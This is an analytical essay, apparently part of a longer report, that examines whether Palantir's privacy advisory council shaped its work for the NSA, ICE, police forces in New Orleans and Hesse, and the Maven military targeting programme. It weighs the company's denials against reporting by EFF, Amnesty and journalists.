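The NSA, the US signals intelligence agency, uses a system called XKEYSCORE to search intercepted internet traffic, including emails, chats, browsing histories and webcam pictures. It returns so much that analysts can struggle to use the results. In 2017 The Intercept published documents from the whistleblower Edward Snowden about XKEYSCORE Helper, a tool built with Palantir's software that loaded those results into Palantir. An analyst could retrieve every internet address in Moscow and Tehran that had visited a certain website at a certain minute, then look for links between the addresses or plot them on a map. One user reported that Palantir cut the initial analysis of three days' activity by at least half.

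Palantir made the intercepted data much more useful, though it did not intercept anything itself. The published material contains only one safeguard for outsiders. The user agreement for Kite, a Palantir plug-in for importing data, forbids users to break the law or violate anyone's privacy. It is hard to see how Palantir could have enforced that against a spy agency. GCHQ, the NSA's British counterpart, did consider hiding some features from inexperienced analysts, but its worry was that they would get distracted.

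The documents about this work date mostly from 2008 to 2011, before Palantir announced the council. The members therefore probably had no say in the original sale, although Palantir could have consulted them as the work went on. Tene said he knew of no such project, which suggests that Palantir did not brief him on what may have been the most intrusive use of its software at the time. But he may have joined late, and other members may have held security clearances that he lacked. The council's advice is not known to have changed anything in the work.

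### Immigration: a limit that Palantir set and then lifted

ICE has two main divisions. Homeland Security Investigations (HSI) pursues cross-border crime such as trafficking and money laundering, while Enforcement and Removal Operations (ERO) finds, detains and deports people. In a letter to Amnesty International in September 2020, Palantir (2020) wrote that it had contracts only with HSI. It said it had "purposefully declined" to work for ERO or Customs and Border Protection (CBP) because it shared Amnesty's concern about serious human rights violations against migrants.

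This is the clearest limit Palantir is known to have placed on its government work. The company based the decision on how a particular government was treating people, and explained it publicly. Courtney Bowman, who signed the letter, described only the privacy engineering team's role in helping staff spot human rights concerns and did not mention outside advisers, so that account gives no basis for crediting the council with the decision.

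The divisions were less separate than the letter suggested. Bowman acknowledged that HSI sometimes used Palantir's case management system, ICM, for the logistics of workplace enforcement, and that this worried many employees, including him. He said that 1,525 of HSI's 44,069 arrests in 2018 were of undocumented workers in such operations. The government's privacy assessments had also described ERO as using Palantir's software, which Bowman called a mistake that his team was trying to get corrected. AFSC's *Palantir Technologies Inc*, a highly critical profile by a Quaker peace organisation, describes ICE using ICM to find and arrest relatives who came forward for children who had crossed the border alone.

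Palantir abandoned the limit in 2025. On 11 April, ICE awarded it a $30 million contract without competitive bidding to build ImmigrationOS, a system to help select people for arrest, track those who leave voluntarily and organise deportations. ICE renewed the contract in September, bringing its value to about $60 million, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *How Palantir shifted course to play key role in ICE deportations* (2025). The contract was small compared with Palantir's 2024 revenue of $2.87 billion, so the money alone does not explain the change.

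Palantir explained its work for ICE to staff on an internal wiki page, which appears in full in 404 Media's *This Is Palantir’s Justification for Building ICE’s Master Database*. The company wrote that public opinion had moved towards stricter enforcement and that it had to "expand our aperture" beyond HSI to support ICE properly. It expected better data to make arrests more accurate and help protect people's legal rights. It also warned that deportations would involve failures and that it could not address many of the risks. Staff from the privacy engineering, legal and leadership teams would stay in close contact with the project's engineers, but Palantir gave the council no role in that arrangement.

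The company later told the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) that negotiations for the pilot had begun under the Biden administration. The wiki partly supports this, since HSI reopened talks about commercial software in late 2024. But those talks concerned HSI's investigations, and according to the wiki, the wider plan took shape by March 2025, under the new administration's priorities.

Palantir's view of its role had changed too. In 2020 Bowman wrote that choosing customers carried "earnest and real moral obligations". In a July 2025 letter, reproduced in Amnesty International's *Palantir* (2025), the company confirmed that some of its new work directly served ERO. It added that it was "not an oversight authority entrusted with scrutinizing or questioning executive branch actors". A privacy adviser to a company that takes this view can still argue for tighter access controls, but has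 much less room to argue that it should refuse to supply a lawful customer.

### ELITE and the Medicaid records

ELITE, the best-documented tool from the new contract, shows ICE officers a map of people they may be able to deport. Officers can open a file on each person, which includes a score for how likely the address is to be current. The addresses come from several sources, including the federal health department. AFSC cites an ICE official as saying that Palantir's technology raised the agency's success rate in locating people from around 27% to just under 80%. More accurate addresses might spare some families from raids meant for previous tenants, but they also make it possible to deport far more people.

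Palantir and its critics disagree about how officers use ELITE's map. In its March 2026 letter to EFF, Palantir wrote that ELITE finds the likely addresses of specific people, such as those with final removal orders or serious criminal charges. But 404 Media's *‘ELITE’*, which draws on internal ICE material and an official's sworn testimony, reports that ICE uses it to find places where many people it might detain may live. EFF also cites a leaked user guide with instructions for switching off filters and displaying every target in a "Special Operations" dataset.

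Both descriptions could be accurate, because a map that shows one person's address will also show a street where 40 such people live. The filters determine which use is easier. This is the sort of design choice Tene said the council advised on. A member could have proposed requiring a supervisor's approval to remove the filters, or limiting the map to a few people at once. It is unknown whether anyone at Palantir or on the council proposed either.

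Some of the addresses came from Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. More than 20 states sued to stop the health department from sharing its records with ICE. In December 2025 Judge Vince Chhabria allowed ICE to receive only certain details, such as addresses and birth dates, about immigrants in those states who had no lawful status. In January officials sent ICE far more, including a file on millions of people, some of whom were in the country legally.

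NPR's *ICE shared Medicaid data it wasn't supposed to have with Palantir* reported in July 2026 that ICE then passed improperly shared data to Palantir. Palantir said it had purged the dataset on the government's instructions. When the states asked how officials had confirmed this, they replied that the data had been sent in a Microsoft Teams chat and deleted there. Palantir's audit logs would presumably not record a file sent by chat. In its March letter, written after the January transfers, Palantir had described the sharing of health department data as limited and governed by law. It may not have known then that officials had broken the court's order.

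Chhabria paused the sharing in late May. On 3 September he ruled that ICE may not have the Medicaid data of immigrants with valid visas, according to Becker's *California judge limits ICE access to Medicaid data*. These restrictions on what ELITE can draw on came from a judge after state governments sued.

The safeguards that depended on ICE worked less well. In April 2025 Palantir had told its staff that it was working with ICE to update the public privacy assessments that the law requires. *ICE Gave New Hires Access to Restricted Info on Palantir App* (Loftus, 2026) reported that the government had still not published one for ELITE by September 2026, and that ICE had let new recruits into the app before they passed background checks. The government was responsible for publishing the assessment and vetting recruits, but Palantir had presented the work on assessments as one way its involvement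 would improve matters.

### Objections from staff and from EFF

Palantir's employees have been much more vocal than its advisers. In a May 2025 letter condemning its work, 13 former employees argued that the company's leaders had abandoned the principles in its code of conduct, under which its software was supposed to protect the vulnerable. They accused large technology companies, including Palantir, of "normalizing authoritarianism". They were few compared with the roughly 4,000 people then working there, but NPR noted that Palantir asks most departing staff to sign non-disparagement agreements, and that many still own its shares. Brianna Katherine Martin, a strategist who resigned that month over the company's ICE work, wrote that Palantir had until recently handled its power in a way she found "refreshing, transparent, and conscionable".

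Two months before the letter, Palantir had cut from the code a detailed pledge against treating people unfairly on grounds such as national origin or citizenship. It now promises to avoid unfair action based on legally protected characteristics. According to a person familiar with the change, cited by The Philadelphia Inquirer, it was a response to Donald Trump's orders on diversity programmes and had nothing to do with ICE.

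ICE renewed the contract despite the protests. When staff objected again in January 2026, the privacy engineering team updated its wiki page to defend the work, according to a Wired report that Futurism summarised. Employees had been learning about the ICE projects from the news. If Palantir told its own staff so little, it probably did not tell the council's part-time outside members more, although executives may tell a small group bound by a confidentiality agreement before they tell thousands of employees.

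Bowman's March 2026 letter to EFF contained several denials about this work, which hold up to different degrees.

- **A master database.** Palantir wrote that it was not building a system to unify databases across federal departments, and that each customer's copy of its software is separate. EFF answered that it had never alleged a single database. Its concern was that ICE officers can search records from many agencies through one screen, which for the person they are looking for makes little difference.
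- **Customs and Border Protection.** Palantir has no contract with the agency, and EFF accepted this. Yet in 2020 the company had presented its absence there as a matter of principle. In 2026 it wrote that it had not ruled out such work and saw many places where its software could help.
- **A database of protesters.** Palantir denied any involvement in one and said it knew of no such effort. In October, observers of ICE operations in Maine alleged in a proposed class action that federal agents had compiled files on them and stored these in ICM, as McKay (2026), in *ICE Is Reportedly Putting ICE Observers, Protesters in a Palantir Database*, reported. If a court finds this true, Palantir's denial could still be literally correct, because agents would have put the files into a general system that it had supplied years earlier.

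Critics have also made mistakes. Amnesty dropped its claim that ImmigrationOS could monitor social media and other open sources after Palantir challenged it. But EFF mainly asked what Palantir had done when it heard of misuse, and Bowman did not describe any cases. EFF concluded that Palantir should end its contract with ICE. Alex Karp told Wired in November 2025 that he had "pulled things" when customers broke the company's code of conduct, so Palantir may have examples it prefers not to share.

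### Policing: New Orleans and Hesse

The Verge reported in February 2018 that Palantir had supplied the New Orleans police with predictive software since 2012. The software identified people likely to commit violence or become victims of it by tracing their connections to gang members and earlier shootings. Palantir provided it free under an arrangement with the mayor's office, so it never went through the usual public purchasing process. Members of the city council told The Verge that they had not heard of it.

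The city let the arrangement lapse within weeks of the report. Palantir's council existed for almost the whole life of the programme, and its members would have been well placed to ask whether the public knew about it. Even if they asked, the programme stayed out of public view until a journalist found it.

Police in the German state of Hesse have used hessenDATA, a system based on Gotham, since 2017. It combines records from separate police databases, which can include witnesses and victims as well as suspects. Civil liberties campaigners challenged the state law that allowed this, along with a similar law in Hamburg, and the Federal Constitutional Court ruled on both in February 2023.

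The court did not prohibit such software. It reasoned that combining old records can reveal new things about a person, so an automated search intrudes on privacy even if the police collected every record lawfully. The more kinds of data and methods a law allows, the stronger the grounds the police must have for a search. Hesse's law let police run very broad searches to prevent serious crimes without first identifying a sufficiently specific danger. The judges struck down Hamburg's provision and gave Hesse until the end of September 2023 to rewrite its own, under tighter conditions until then. Hesse amended its law and kept the software.

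The ruling bound the state, not Palantir, but it did more than product advice could. An adviser can suggest that the software prompt officers for a reason, whereas the court decided which reasons are sufficient. It also required the legislature to write the essential limits into law, so that a later change of settings cannot remove them. The council already had European members when Hesse began using the system, but none is known to have taken a public position on the case.

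Politicians can also refuse the software outright. According to AFSC, London's mayor, Sadiq Khan, blocked a £50 million contract between Palantir and the Metropolitan Police in May 2026, after campaigners called for the city to cut ties with the company.

### Military AI: Maven and the war on Iran

Google worked on Maven, the US military's programme for analysing drone footage, until its employees protested in 2018. In their protest letter, they said they did not want Google to join the ranks of companies such as Palantir. Google gave up the work, Palantir took it on, and the programme grew. This supports Palantir's argument that refusing a contract may only hand it to someone else.

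Maven now combines drone footage with data from satellites, ships and other sensors to suggest targets. AFSC reports that the army's 18th Airborne Corps identified about ten targets a day in Iraq in 2017 and reached 70 a day with Maven during the war in Ukraine. The corps has used Maven to reduce the steps people perform in a strike from six to two, deciding to act and carrying out the action. The person deciding therefore depends heavily on what the software has gathered and filtered.

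Palantir says it has built the law of war into its defence software, but the claim is hard to assess because the company did not tell EFF which principles it used or how. The law requires armed forces to distinguish civilians from combatants and to take precautions before attacking, so the software might, for example, check each proposed target against a list of schools and hospitals. A council of privacy lawyers could have contributed to such a feature, although the law of war is not their usual field.

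The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026, and Maven helped American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. One strike destroyed a school in the city of Minab and killed about 120 children, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026). AFSC puts the civilian death toll at 175 and says the military probably chose the target through Maven. Press reports citing US officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and overreliance on AI. The Pentagon had not released its findings by late November. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026).

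AFSC's "likely" is stronger than the published evidence supports, but Palantir's answer is also narrow. If the military's records still listed the school as a military building, the software could have worked as designed and put it on the target list. A check against a list of protected sites would also have failed if that list was equally out of date. A prominent warning that nobody had confirmed the information for years might have helped, as might a rule that such targets be reviewed again before a strike. It is not public whether Maven had either safeguard, or whether officers overrode them.

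No source connects the council with Maven. Secrecy would explain that, as would Karp's preference for giving the Defense Department wide freedom in how it uses AI. Since the strike, neither Palantir nor the Pentagon has announced a change to the system that can be traced to outside advice.

### What silence can prove

The public record would look much the same whether Palantir never told the council about these projects, or the members approved them, objected and lost, or won changes that outsiders can't see. Secrecy laws cover most of the work for the NSA and Maven, so silence would be expected in all four cases and is almost no evidence of which one occurred.

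The ICE work is different because Palantir has explained its safeguards there at length. It did not mention the council in its explanations to Amnesty in 2020, its own staff in 2025 or EFF in 2026. The omission from the 2025 wiki page is the most significant, because Palantir wrote that page for employees who were uneasy about the project, and hearing that outside law professors had reviewed the plans would have reassured them. The most likely explanation is that the council had no formal part in the decision.

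A member may still have spoken privately with Bowman in 2019 and helped bring about the refusal to work for ERO, since good advice is often given in private. But without evidence, an outsider has as much reason to blame the council for the contract Palantir signed in 2025 as to credit it with that refusal.
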